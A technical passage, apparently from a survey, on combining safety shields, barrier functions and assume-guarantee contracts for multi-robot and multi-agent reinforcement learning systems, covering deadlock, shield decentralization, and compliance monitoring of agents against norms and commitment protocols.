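Cohen and colleagues proved that conflicts never arise when the rules set a lower and an upper limit for each of several quantities and the controller can steer each quantity independently of the others. The proof assumes inputs can be of any size, but real motors and brakes have limits. If one rule requires 3 kilowatts for a robot's wheels and another requires 3 kilowatts for its arm, a 5-kilowatt battery can meet either demand but not both.

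*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) addresses such limits with a method that lets engineers design a barrier function for each rule separately. The method then ensures that the combined region is a viability domain, meaning that from every state in it some available input keeps the system inside. This is the continuous counterpart of recomputing the safe region in the corridor. Breeden and Panagou demonstrated the method in a simulation of a system that controls its orientation.

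### Avoiding collisions without reaching the goal

Even compatible conditions can keep robots from their goals. Suppose two robots drive straight at each other, and each has its goal behind the other. Each robot's ordinary controller pushes it forward, and the barrier condition holds it back more strongly as the gap closes. Both stop where the two effects cancel. The conditions remain compatible throughout because staying still is always permitted, and no safety monitor detects a violation.

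Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, proved that such deadlocks exist for the barrier-function controllers they study and lie on the boundary of the safe region. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) identifies controller settings, starting positions and goals that always lead to deadlock. Both papers present a decentralised procedure that gets the robots out of a deadlock and to their goals. Grover and colleagues ran the 2019 procedure in simulations with two and three robots and on real Khepera-IV robots. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when agents need such a procedure.

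Another approach is to prevent the deadlock. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) considers robots whose corridors cross in a shared zone. A central controller chooses accelerations close to those each robot's own controller requests, and a preference for each pair of robots influences which one yields. The central controller rules out a complete standstill if two conditions hold: every robot's own controller requests acceleration when all the robots are at rest, and at least one robot has precedence over all the others, which breaks the tie that holds the head-on robots in place.

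In simulations, two robots started at rest 30 metres from the centre of the zone, with a target speed of 3 metres per second. They never occupied the unsafe region together, and swapping the preference swapped their crossing order. Each calculation took 1.4 milliseconds on average. When the robot with precedence failed 10 metres from the centre and braked, the other robot went first despite the preference. If the failure occurred inside the unsafe region, the other robot stopped at the region's edge, which is safe but leaves it stuck until someone clears the way.

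The simulations involved only two robots, and the proof rules out a standstill only before the first robot has cleared the zone. With three or more, the remaining robots could still block one another. The controller is also cautious because it assumes that robots brake with 30% of their full force. At 3 metres per second, it allows 4.4 metres for stopping, although full braking would take 1.3 metres.

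The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists guarantees that combine safety and liveness among the field's open problems. Rostomyan and colleagues solve part of this problem for robots on fixed, straight paths under central control.

### Ways to resolve a clash

When two shields are incompatible, engineers can rank the rules, weaken one of them or build a combined shield.

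The simplest repair is to rank the rules and break the lower-ranked one whenever two conflict. If the collision rule ranks above the deadline, A is late whenever B enters at the last moment. Ranking the agents instead does less harm. When Bharadwaj and colleagues give one drone priority, every safety rule still holds, and only the other drones do worse at their tasks.

A combined shield enforces all the rules if they are realizable together, but the teams can no longer work separately. Someone has to collect all the rules, the shield may need to observe everything they mention, and each new rule requires another calculation.

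Sometimes no combined shield exists. In the corridor example, if both robots choose at the same moment, A can't guarantee both the collision rule and the deadline. Engineers can then weaken the deadline so that A must have entered the corridor by the third step after B gets across. While both robots wait, both shields now permit A to stay, and once B is across, both permit A to enter. The two separate shields are therefore compatible without recomputation, but A may wait forever if B never enters.

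Pandya and Wakankar showed that weakening a rule never reduces what its most permissive supervisor allows and never makes a realizable rule unrealizable. The calculation doesn't determine how much to weaken the rule, which requires a judgement about the objective.

Engineers can sometimes weaken the condition a controller enforces without weakening the rule behind it. Rostomyan and colleagues let their controller relax the barrier condition when the brakes can't meet it, so that a solution always exists. To compensate, they enlarge the safety margin. If the relaxation never exceeds δ, the original rule still holds as long as

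d₀² ≥ d² + δ/α

where d is the margin the rule requires and d₀ is the margin the controller uses. The robots give up space instead of safety.

### How much a shield should permit

A shield that makes every robot stand still is safe but defeats the objective. In Yang and Yoshida's grid tests, few runs reached the targets even under a shield that was merely cautious. Engineers can check for the extreme case before building anything by treating "always, the agent takes an action that its shield permits" as a local rule and testing whether it is satisfiable together with the global objective.

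A single controller that observes everything has one most permissive shield for each realizable safety property, and that shield blocks an action only when necessary to guarantee the property. Separate shields for separate agents have no unique best solution. When both robots wait at the corridor and choose at the same moment, the shields can let A enter and hold B back, or the reverse. Each arrangement permits something the other blocks, and neither can permit more without risking a collision. Designers have to pick one, and each robot's shield is then correct only if the other robot follows the same arrangement.

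## Contracts: local properties that rely on one another

In the corridor, robot A can safely enter only if robot B stays out, so a shield that lets A enter depends on how B behaves. A contract states this dependence explicitly. It pairs an assumption about the other components with a guarantee that the component gives as long as the assumption holds. The usual notation is:

⟨assumption⟩ component ⟨guarantee⟩

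If A assumes nothing about B, it cannot guarantee that it will get across without a collision, because B might copy its every move. If A can assume that B stays out until A is across, A can guarantee this by entering at once.

### Chains of guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines contracts into a proof about the whole system. Three contracts are enough for the corridor:

1. ⟨nothing⟩ B ⟨B stays out until A is across⟩
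2. ⟨B stays out until A is across⟩ A ⟨A gets across without meeting B⟩
3. ⟨A gets across⟩ B ⟨B gets across⟩

B can keep the first contract by waiting, whatever A does. That contract's guarantee satisfies A's assumption, and A's guarantee satisfies the assumption B needs for its own crossing.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard rule for a chain of components C₁ to Cₙ and a global safety property φ. If

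⟨nothing⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

all hold, then the components together guarantee φ. Each proof involves one component and one assumption, so nobody has to analyse the whole system at once.

A suitable assumption always exists if the components are fixed and the system has the property. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this for two communicating programs by using one complete program as the assumption about how that program behaves. Checking against the complete program saves no work, so a useful assumption has to leave out most of its details. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) discusses the weakest assumption, which excludes only behaviour that would let the component violate the property.

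An assume-guarantee rule that is sound for safety may be unsound for other properties. *Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based Systems* (2011) presents one that is unsound for freedom from deadlock, so a system that passes it could still get stuck.

### Why circular reliance can fail

Now suppose that A's program is to enter once B is across, and B's program is to enter once A is across. Both of these contracts hold:

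- ⟨B eventually gets across⟩ A ⟨A eventually gets across⟩
- ⟨A eventually gets across⟩ B ⟨B eventually gets across⟩

Both robots wait forever, and each contract holds only because its assumption is false. If we used each guarantee to justify the other contract's assumption, we would wrongly conclude that both robots get across.

In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport explain that rules for combining components are subtle because a component has to meet its specification only while its environment, which includes the other components, behaves as assumed.

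Safety properties can cause the same problem. Suppose A guarantees never to enter as long as B never enters, and B gives the matching guarantee. If we read each contract as "the assumption implies the guarantee" over the complete trace, both hold even when both robots enter. A's contract holds even if A enters at step 3 and B only enters at step 10, because B's entry makes A's assumption false.

Abadi and Lamport later gave a better formulation in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). The guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. If B has stayed out up to step t, A must stay out up to step t + 1. Both must also be out at the start.

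Circular reliance on safety properties is then sound. Suppose some guarantee fails, and consider the first step at which one does. Every guarantee held before that step, so every assumption did too. But each guarantee must hold for one step longer than its assumption does, so none can fail at this step, which is a contradiction. A monitor can use this formulation to identify which robot broke its contract first.

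The argument does not work for liveness, because no single step violates a liveness property. When both robots wait forever, there is no first step at which either fails to cross.

*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) is about the software that chooses routes in computer networks. It includes time in the assumptions, which provides the order that the proof needs, so engineers don't have to arrange the components in a fixed sequence.

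Even a sound rule may fail to prove a true property. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* gives simple examples for several established rules, most of them involving liveness. A failed proof therefore does not show that the system is faulty.

### Cars that rely on the car behind

Brorholt and colleagues apply ordered contracts to shields. Their main example is a line of cars with an uncontrolled car at the front. Once a second, an agent in each of the other cars chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², decelerate at 2 m/s² or keep its speed. Each agent observes its own car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The global objective is to keep every gap above 0 and below 200 metres.

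The obvious local property for each agent is to keep the gap in front of its own car within these limits. Only the rearmost car's agent can guarantee this, because any other car might be hit from behind. A collision leaves both cars stopped and uncontrollable, so the agent of the car that was hit can no longer maintain the gap in front. Letting the agent observe the car behind doesn't help, because it still can't prevent the crash.

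The solution is to build the shields from back to front. The rearmost car's shield guarantees, without any assumptions, that the car will not hit the one ahead. The agent in the next car forward can rely on this guarantee, so a shield can be built for the gap in front of it. The same step then works for each car further forward.

In general, the designer numbers the agents and gives each a local property, so that the properties together imply the global objective. To build the shield for agent i, a program:

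1. removes from the model all behaviour that the properties of agents 1 to i − 1 rule out;
2. reduces the model to what agent i can observe;
3. solves the safety game for agent i's property in the reduced model.

Agent 1 relies on nobody, and no agent relies on one with a higher number, so the reasoning cannot become circular.

If the reduction in step 2 uses an ordinary projection, the resulting shields can together allow an unsafe state. Suppose two agents each control one bit and observe only that bit. Both bits start at 0, either agent may set its own to 1, and the only unsafe state is (1,1). An ordinary projection counts an observation as safe if at least one matching state is safe. Agent 1 observing a 1 therefore counts as safe because (1,0) is safe, and agent 2 observing a 1 counts as safe because (0,1) is safe. Each shield therefore lets its agent set its bit to 1, and the system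 can reach (1,1).

Brorholt and colleagues therefore use a restricted projection, which counts an observation as safe only if every matching state is safe. Under this projection, neither agent may set its bit, which is safe but stricter than necessary. The designer can allow more actions by choosing different local properties. If agent 2's property is that its bit stays 0, agent 1 needs no restriction, and the global objective still holds.

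Computing shields from small local models is much faster than computing one central shield. For three cars, two of them controlled, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the original limit of 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield served all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

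The researchers also trained agents to follow closely under these shields and observed no safety violations. The best unshielded agents kept smaller gaps, with distances adding up to 16,854 over an episode, compared with 26,435 for the best shielded agents. But the unshielded agents drove so close together that they risked a crash.

Their other case study is a chemical plant with ten connected production units and two consumers. The global objective is that no unit overflows and that units 9 and 10 never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee alone that it won't run empty, because its outside supplier may not cover the demand. The researchers therefore required that no unit ever run empty, which goes beyond the global objective. Units 1 to 3 rely on no other unit, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on through the plant. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

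### Guarantees that hold only together

In some tasks, the guarantees cannot be proved one after another. Suppose two robots carry a crate, and if either lets go, the other loses its grip too. Each robot's local property is that it keeps its grip. Neither can guarantee this without relying on the other, so neither guarantee can be proved first.

Adalat and colleagues check all the guarantees at once. In their method, a contract is a list of local safety formulas, one for each agent, and each agent may assume that all the other formulas hold. A program checks the list as follows:

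1. Translate each formula into an automaton that enters a permanent "bad" state as soon as no continuation can satisfy the formula.
2. Combine the states of the environment with the states of all the automata. The result is called the product.
3. Start with every combined state in which no automaton is in a bad state.
4. Keep a state only if there is a non-empty set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of permitted actions leads only to states still in the collection.
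5. Repeat step 4 until nothing changes. The states that remain are the greatest fixed point, or winning region.

The contract is certified if the formulas together imply the global safety property and the starting state is in the winning region. The permitted actions then become the agents' shields.

A state passes step 4 if it has at least one safe joint action, just as it would with a central controller, because the program can restrict each agent to its part of that action. But the shields may have to permit fewer joint actions than a central controller could, because the agents choose separately and every combination of their permitted actions has to be safe. In the crate example, the program can restrict each robot to holding on, which keeps the crate up, so the state remains in the winning region.

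This also explains why the circular reliance is sound. The system starts in the winning region, and every combination of permitted actions keeps it there. By induction, no automaton ever reaches a bad state, so all the formulas hold and the global property follows. The method excludes liveness formulas, so it cannot be used to wrongly prove that two robots get across when each is waiting for the other.

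In the example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only (1,1) is unsafe, the team does best with (1,0). Independent shields permit only (0,0). Contracts give the designer more options:

| Agent 1's formula | Agent 2's formula | Certified? | Permitted joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no restriction | no restriction | no, because (1,1) is possible | none |
| always choose 0 | always choose 0 | yes | (0,0) |
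| no restriction | always choose 0 | yes | (0,0) and (1,0) |
| always choose 1 | always choose 0 | yes | (1,0) |

The last contract permits fewer actions than the one above it, but the agents do not need to coordinate under it. Adalat and colleagues therefore choose between contracts by reward rather than by how many actions they permit. Certification alone is not enough to choose a contract, because one under which neither robot ever enters the corridor would also pass.

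Before training, their program builds a library of certified contracts. During training, it tries each contract for several episodes, then favours those with high recent team reward, usually with a bonus for contracts it has tried less often. The agents change contracts only between episodes. They must all use the same one, because if A followed a contract that let A go first while B followed one that let B go first, both could enter the corridor at once.

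Every contract in the library is safe, so the agents remain safe while the program experiments. Adalat and colleagues also proved that the library preserves the best safe behaviour if at least one of its contracts permits that behaviour. They did not prove that the learning process will find it.

The method requires that each agent can work out its permitted actions from the active contract and its own observations. The product contains the state of the whole environment and an automaton for each agent, so it can grow exponentially with the number of agents. These contracts remove the need for central control while the system runs, but they don't reduce computation the way Brorholt and colleagues' small local models do.

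### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested their method in six simulated environments, whose standard versions had two or three controlled agents:

| Environment | Safety objective | Do independent shields exist? | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | keep the gaps within limits | yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland | prevent deadlock between trains | yes | 4,097 | 337 |
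| Level-Based Foraging | never try to collect food without enough help | yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector | keep reserved routes clear | no | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE, a warehouse | do not block a robot that is delivering a shelf | no | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | keep a way back open for a runner | no | 2 | 1 |

The cars here are slower and fewer than in the earlier platoon, and independent shields exist for this version.

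In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, heads for a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered. Without a contract, the runner has to allow for anything the others might do, so it can never enter a doorway, because an agent might step off its plate. Under the certified contract, the other two agents stay on their plates until the goal is reached, so the runner can go through.

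In Connector, an agent cannot force another off its reserved route. A contract can require the other agent to keep off it.

In settings where independent shields exist, contracts increased the reward and brought it closer to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield. Adalat and colleagues show the rewards only as curves from three runs per setting, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to build the library.

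### Splitting a central shield

Another approach is to compute a central shield and then divide it among the agents. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) starts with one safe joint action in each state and permits each agent to take its part in that action. It then considers the agents' other actions one at a time, and permits an action only if every joint action this adds is safe and the agents can still work out the shield's next state from what they observe.

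Suppose the program starts with (0,0) in the example with two choices. If it handles agent 1 first, it permits agent 1 to choose 1 because (1,0) is safe. It must then forbid agent 2 to choose 1, since (1,1) would become possible. This gives the same result as the contract that agent 2 always chooses 0. The order is arbitrary, but if the program handles agent 2 first, agent 2 may choose 1 and agent 1 may not, so the team loses its best outcome.

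In tests with two agents on a grid, each agent had five actions, so there were 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.30 of them on average, and the separate shields permitted 22.07. The separate shields are most restrictive when the agents are close together, which can't be seen from the average. In evaluation, neither kind of shield allowed a collision. Rewards were similar on most of the maps, though on one map with random starting positions the average reward fell from 88.4 to 80.3.

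Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. But the size of a central shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several models of the environments with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. An error in the model can make the shields unsafe even if the program splits the central shield correctly.

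This method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) removes that requirement. In one of its examples, two agents must choose the same action in one situation and different actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell which situation they are in. If the program fixes agent 2's action in advance, agent 1 can match it or differ as the situation requires, but if it fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 lacks the information to choose correctly.

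A program that chooses permitted actions separately for each situation may fix the wrong agent. The 2024 method considers all the situations together and passes the problem to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values satisfying a logical formula. The formula requires three things:

- For each state, the program chooses one set of permitted actions per agent, and every combination must be safe.
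- If an action is forbidden in some state, the agent may not take it after any observation that could come from that state.
- After every observation, the agent has at least one permitted action.

The search always stops but can miss a shield that exists, which is unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable.

The hardest tests involved agents that could see only adjacent squares, had to move at every step and carried flashlights that needed time to recharge. Only the SAT method found separate shields. On a six-by-six grid with a recharge time of five steps, the average reward was −20.6 when the shields used only the current observation and 56.0 when they also used the previous step. A shield can permit more moves if it remembers where the other agent just was. Unshielded agents averaged a much higher reward, 83.5, but also 5.2 safety violations per 100 episodes.

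### Objectives that agents meet to a degree

In the contracts so far, an objective is either met or not met. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, use a version of LTL that gives each trace a score from 0 to 1. The system must achieve the best possible total score for each sequence of outside events.

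Their example has two delivery vehicles and a third vehicle that provides video from a construction site. After every call, the video vehicle and at least one delivery vehicle must arrive within two time steps. Meeting this shared requirement counts for half the total score, and each vehicle's own objective counts for a sixth.

A delivery vehicle scores 1 on its own objective if it never travels in bad weather and keeps returning to its base for two steps at a time. If it travels in bad weather even once, it scores ½, and if it fails to keep returning for two steps, it scores 0. When calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. There are three ways to achieve it:

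| Who answers the calls | Delivery vehicle 1 | Delivery vehicle 2 | Video vehicle | Shared requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both delivery vehicles, in turn | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| delivery vehicle 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| delivery vehicle 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |

The agents must make compatible choices. For example, if each delivery vehicle leaves the calls to the other, the shared requirement fails. A quantitative contract therefore has two parts. One lists the combinations of individual scores that the agents may aim for in given circumstances. The other contains assumptions and guarantees that coordinate their behaviour.

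Dewes and Dimitrova also require that an agent's actions cannot violate its own assumption. Otherwise the agent could release itself from its guarantee.

A system in which every agent satisfies its part of the contract provably achieves the best possible score. Conversely, every system that achieves this score satisfies some contract. As with the result for two fixed programs, the proof of the converse uses a contract that prescribes each agent's exact behaviour, so it does not help find a simpler contract.

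Checking the contract was faster than checking the whole system in three of six tests, which had three to six agents. In two of those three, the contract check took 329 and 439 seconds, while the whole-system check did not finish within 30 minutes. The whole-system check was faster in the other three tests, two on small robot examples and one with four agents, because the contract method performs more separate operations.

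Contracts save more time when engineers change a single agent, because they can check its new program against the existing contract without rechecking the other agents. This check took between 0.2 and 24 seconds in the tests.

Changing an objective requires more care. Suppose delivery vehicle 1 no longer loses points for travelling in bad weather. Its old program still satisfies its part of the contract, but if the contract makes vehicle 2 travel in bad weather, the system may no longer achieve the best possible score, since vehicle 1 could now make those trips without a penalty. Relaxing an ordinary requirement never invalidates a system that met the stricter version, but relaxing an objective can, because it can raise the best possible score.

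### Where the local properties come from

All these methods need either suitable local properties or a central shield from which to derive local restrictions. Brorholt and colleagues call finding the properties "an art" and chose them by hand in both case studies. For the cars, they used the part of the global objective that concerned each gap. For the chemical plant, they had to recognise that units that supply others must not run empty either.

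Software can help when the components already exist. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* lists earlier methods that derive assumptions automatically, by computing fixed points over local statements or by learning. The task is harder when designers still have to build or train the agents, because they know neither the guarantees nor how the agents will behave. Brorholt and colleagues suggest trial and error for this case, for example with a genetic algorithm.

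Adalat and colleagues automate part of the search by generating many combinations of short formulas and certifying those that pass. With 100 candidate formulas per agent, there are 10,000 possible contracts for two agents and a million for three, so the program limits the length of the formulas and the number of contracts it considers.

In five of the six environments, the program considered one more candidate than the limit the researchers had set, which indicates that it stopped because it reached the limit, not because it ran out of candidates. The number stayed below the limit only in the warehouse. A certified contract is safe however the program found it, but a suitable contract may exist even if the search fails to find one.

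The certified contracts were also less varied than their number suggests. In each environment, at most two of the contracts the program kept required more than the global safety property, and in the warehouse none did. Most of the others were probably different ways of stating the same property.

The search also depends on which facts designers let the formulas mention. In these experiments it did not use "weak until", so it could not directly express the corridor rule that B stays out until A is across. In Pressure Plate, the designers supplied a fact that is true as long as an agent has not left its plate before the goal is reached, and the search only had to require that this fact always hold. That fact already contained the main idea of the contract, which the search could not have found from the agents' positions alone.

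Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn shields without a model of the environment or a safety specification. Engineers therefore don't need to write local properties, but they also have no stated global property to check the shields against.

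## Compliance checking: whether behaviour follows a shared set of rules

A contract that lets robot A enter the corridor because robot B stays out is useful only if B really does stay out. Compliance is agreement between behaviour and rules, whereas consistency concerns the rules alone. The term "compliance checking" covers three different comparisons, and engineers need to keep all of them apart from consistency checking:

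| Check | What engineers compare | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance of a run | one recorded run with the rules | this run has broken no rule so far |
| Compliance of a design | every run of a model with the rules | no run of the model breaks a rule |
| Compliance of a document | a requirements text with a standard | the text has the form the standard requires |
| Consistency | the rules with each other | at least one trace satisfies them all |

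Vuotto uses "compliance checking" in the third sense, which includes testing whether requirements follow a restricted grammar and vocabulary. Checking names against an approved list would catch "armidle" as a misspelling of "arm_idle". But requirements can follow every guideline and still contradict each other, for example by requiring a valve to be open and closed at once.

### When the rules are at fault

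Suppose again that each robot must stay out until the other is across, and that each must get across. No behaviour can comply with both robots' rules. If A stops waiting and enters, its monitor reports a violation. Once A is across, B can cross without breaking its own rule. The monitors then report a violation only by A, although A's program may be no worse than B's.

Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environment*, describe the effect on a rule-following agent as paralysis, because whatever it does or refrains from doing breaks a rule. After a violation, engineers can look for the cause by asking:

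1. Can any trace satisfy all the rules? If not, the rules are at fault.
2. Had another agent already broken a rule that this agent relied on? If so, engineers should investigate the earlier breach.
3. At any earlier step, did the agent have a way to keep its rule whatever the others lawfully did? If it did, the agent departed from it and is at fault. If it never did, the rule demanded more than the agent could guarantee.

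Compliance is also weak evidence that the objective is met if the rules are insufficient. When the two robots that look before they enter collide, both have followed their rules, and their monitors correctly report no violation.

### Judging agents by their messages

Engineers can check a design only if they have access to it. Companies that supply agents to a shared marketplace may treat their programs as trade secrets. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (Venkatraman and Singh, 1999) therefore presents a method for judging agents only by the messages they exchange.

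The main example is a fish market. An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder answers "Yes" or "No". If exactly one bidder says "Yes", the auctioneer sells the fish to that bidder. Otherwise the auctioneer may change the price and try again.

Venkatraman and Singh describe such rules in terms of commitments. A commitment is a promise by one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor, to bring about some condition. By announcing a price, the auctioneer promises to deliver the fish if there is exactly one "Yes". By saying "Yes", a bidder promises to pay if the fish arrive. A second "Yes" releases the auctioneer from the promise, and the bidder is released from paying if the fish are spoiled.

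Agents can do six things with a commitment: create it, fulfil it, cancel it, release the debtor from it, delegate it to a new debtor or assign it to a new creditor. The check works as follows:

1. Each agent records the messages it sends and receives, with their timestamps.
2. A program uses the timestamps to put the messages in order, as far as they have one.
3. It translates each message into operations on commitments.
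4. A model checker tests whether the recorded run satisfies the protocol.

The timestamps are vector clocks, which contain one counter for each agent. An agent adds one to its own counter at every event and attaches all the counters to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it also sets each of the other counters to the larger of its current value and the value in the message.

In one run with an auctioneer and two bidders, the first bidder's "No" has the timestamp [1,2,0] and the second bidder's has [2,0,2]. Each timestamp is larger than the other in at least one position, so the messages have no fixed order. The first bidder later says "Yes" to a lower price, with the timestamp [5,4,2]. This is at least as large as [2,0,2] in every position, so the "Yes" came after the second bidder's "No". The agents can work out this order without sending their messages through a central computer.

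Venkatraman and Singh designed the message patterns so that a creditor always sees both the message that creates a commitment and the message that ends it. For example, a debtor who delegates a commitment has to tell the creditor as well as the new debtor. They proved that an agent who sees all the commitments a rule mentions reaches the same verdict from its own record as it would from the complete record.

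The auctioneer can therefore tell when a bidder backs out of a successful bid, but a bidder usually can't tell whether the auctioneer has followed the rules. If a bidder says "Yes" and receives no fish, the auctioneer may have cheated, or another bidder may also have said "Yes". The first bidder's record is the same in both cases. All the bidders together can settle the question by pooling their records, and so can anyone who hears every bid in a noisy market.

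The method can show that a design is faulty but never that it is correct, because an agent that complies in one run may act differently in other circumstances. A single violation is enough to prove that the system doesn't always follow the protocol.

Venkatraman and Singh's method also sets no deadlines for promises. A bidder must pay "eventually", so an unpaid bill counts as a violation only once the run is over. The method assumes that every message arrives and that nobody forges timestamps. Venkatraman and Singh left to future work the problem of agents that fake messages or deny receiving them.

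The fish market also shows that agents can comply with a protocol and still achieve little. The protocol lets the auctioneer raise or lower the price after a round without a "Yes". An auctioneer who always raised it after such a round would break no rule but might never sell any fish.

### Agreeing on the evidence

Agents may dispute what happened as well as whether it broke a rule. *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems*, published in 2009, proposes a general architecture for observing agents and recognising whether their behaviour complies with norms or violates them. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues extend this architecture and explain why the choice of evidence matters.

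In one example, a supplier notifies a buyer that goods are in stock. Within seven days, the buyer must either cancel the order or accept it, and if the buyer accepts, the finance department must pay. If the monitor relies on the supplier to report the payment, the supplier could conceal it and get the finance department punished. If the monitor instead accepts a message from the finance department that it has paid, the department can send the message and keep the money.

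The agents therefore have to agree in advance which facts count as keeping or breaking each rule and who reports those facts. Here they could agree that money in the supplier's account counts as payment and that a trusted observer checks the account.

The monitor receives the observers' reports and follows a small graph for each rule. The graph shows when the rule comes into force, what it requires, and when it expires. Some rules, such as the rule that a driver must keep to the left, can be broken, then kept, then broken again. By the definition of a safety property, a single lapse violates the rule for the whole trace. A monitor that supports penalties must also report when each lapse begins and ends.

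Modgil and colleagues represent each rule separately so that the monitor can work with many kinds of system. This is a drawback when two rules conflict, because a graph for one rule can't show that the agent broke it because of another rule. They require monitors to explain violations so that mitigating circumstances can be considered, but describe their graphs' explanations as rudimentary. They built a prototype and used it on agents bound by an aerospace contract, which shows that the architecture can be implemented.

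*Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies where to place monitors on a limited budget when each monitor can determine the state of only part of the system.

This approach lets agents break rules and then penalises them. A penalty may persuade a company to pay its bills, but it can't undo a collision. Engineers need a shield to prevent violations that cause irreversible harm.

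### Checking a design against a contract

If engineers have a model of the agents, they can examine all possible runs before the system starts. In *Towards verifying compliance in agent-based Web service compositions*, Lomuscio, Qu and Solanki (2008) did this for a contract between seven parties. A client orders software from a main provider, which combines its own components with those of a second provider. The other parties are a testing agency, an insurer, a hardware supplier and a technical expert.

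An agent's state is green if the agent is complying with its contracts and red if it isn't. For example, if the client asks for changes after the second progress update, it enters a red state. It can return to a green one by paying a penalty or withdrawing the request. A model checker can test statements such as "whenever this agent is in a green state, the objective is still attainable" or "after every violation, this agent can return to compliance".

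The model had about two million (2²¹) global states. Checking eight properties took 41 minutes and 111 megabytes of memory. The model used 19 agents to represent the seven parties, because a party that does several things at once needs a separate agent for each.

One property was that whenever the main provider complies, it knows that the contract can still succeed. The checker found this to be false, because the software may fail its tests even if the provider has done everything the contract requires, and the client always cancels after a third failure.

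The checker also confirmed a property that Lomuscio and colleagues describe as the possibility of delivery when all seven parties comply. But their formula requires only that delivery be reachable from certain states in which everyone complies. The parties don't have to keep complying until delivery, so the formula could hold even if delivery always involved a breach.

The checker also found that it was impossible for the second provider to comply at first and then withhold its component for good. The contract lists withholding the component as a breach with no remedy, so the model may have left out that breach. Lomuscio and colleagues don't explain the result.

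In both cases, the results depend heavily on the formulas and the labels. The model doesn't contain the contract itself, and there was no automatic way to derive the green and red states from a contract. If the modeller colours a state wrongly, the checker will prove something about the wrong rules.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Researchers who study multi-agent systems usually call shared rules "norms" and divide them into three kinds. An obligation requires an action or a state of affairs, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one. A prohibition is a safety property, and so is an obligation with a deadline, but no trace can violate a permission.

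Santos, Zahn and colleagues survey how norms clash in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*. The simplest case is an obligation and a prohibition on the same action. Two obligations also conflict if the agent can't carry out both. If one norm permits an action and another prohibits it, the agent can comply with both by not acting, so some researchers call this an inconsistency rather than a conflict. A satisfiability check would not detect it. Designers who use a shield still have to decide which norm takes priority, because the shield must either allow the action or block it.

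Some conflicts can be seen from the norms alone, but others depend on facts about the setting. For example, one norm may require A to get across while another forbids A from ever being inside the corridor. These norms mention different things, and they conflict only because the corridor is the only way across.

Norms often contain variables, which let one norm cover many actions. In *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems*, Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007) detect conflicts between such norms by unification, which looks for variable values that make two expressions identical. In their example, a warehouse manager is forbidden to deliver anything to a certain client. The client then pays for 350 kilograms of copper, which creates an obligation to deliver it. The prohibition and the obligation conflict because both apply to the same action when the item is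 copper and the quantity is 350.

Gaertner and colleagues conclude that it is intractable to check in advance whether agents' actions could ever cause a conflict. They therefore look for conflicts while the system runs, each time someone adds a norm.

Every detection method that Santos and colleagues found compares norms two at a time, so it could miss the three-way corridor conflict among the two courtesy rules and A's deadline.

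Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use a satisfiability checker, which can examine more than two rules together. Their rules take the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z". One requires a robot to start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. A rule that protects privacy may clash with one for claustrophobic patients, who may insist on keeping the curtains open.

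Teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers used the tool on 233 rules in nine case studies and dealt with 62 problems. Some of these were redundant rules or rules that were too strict or too weak, so not all of them were contradictions. The result is still better evidence that the check finds real faults than the Honeywell study, which found no contradictions.

### Deciding which rule prevails

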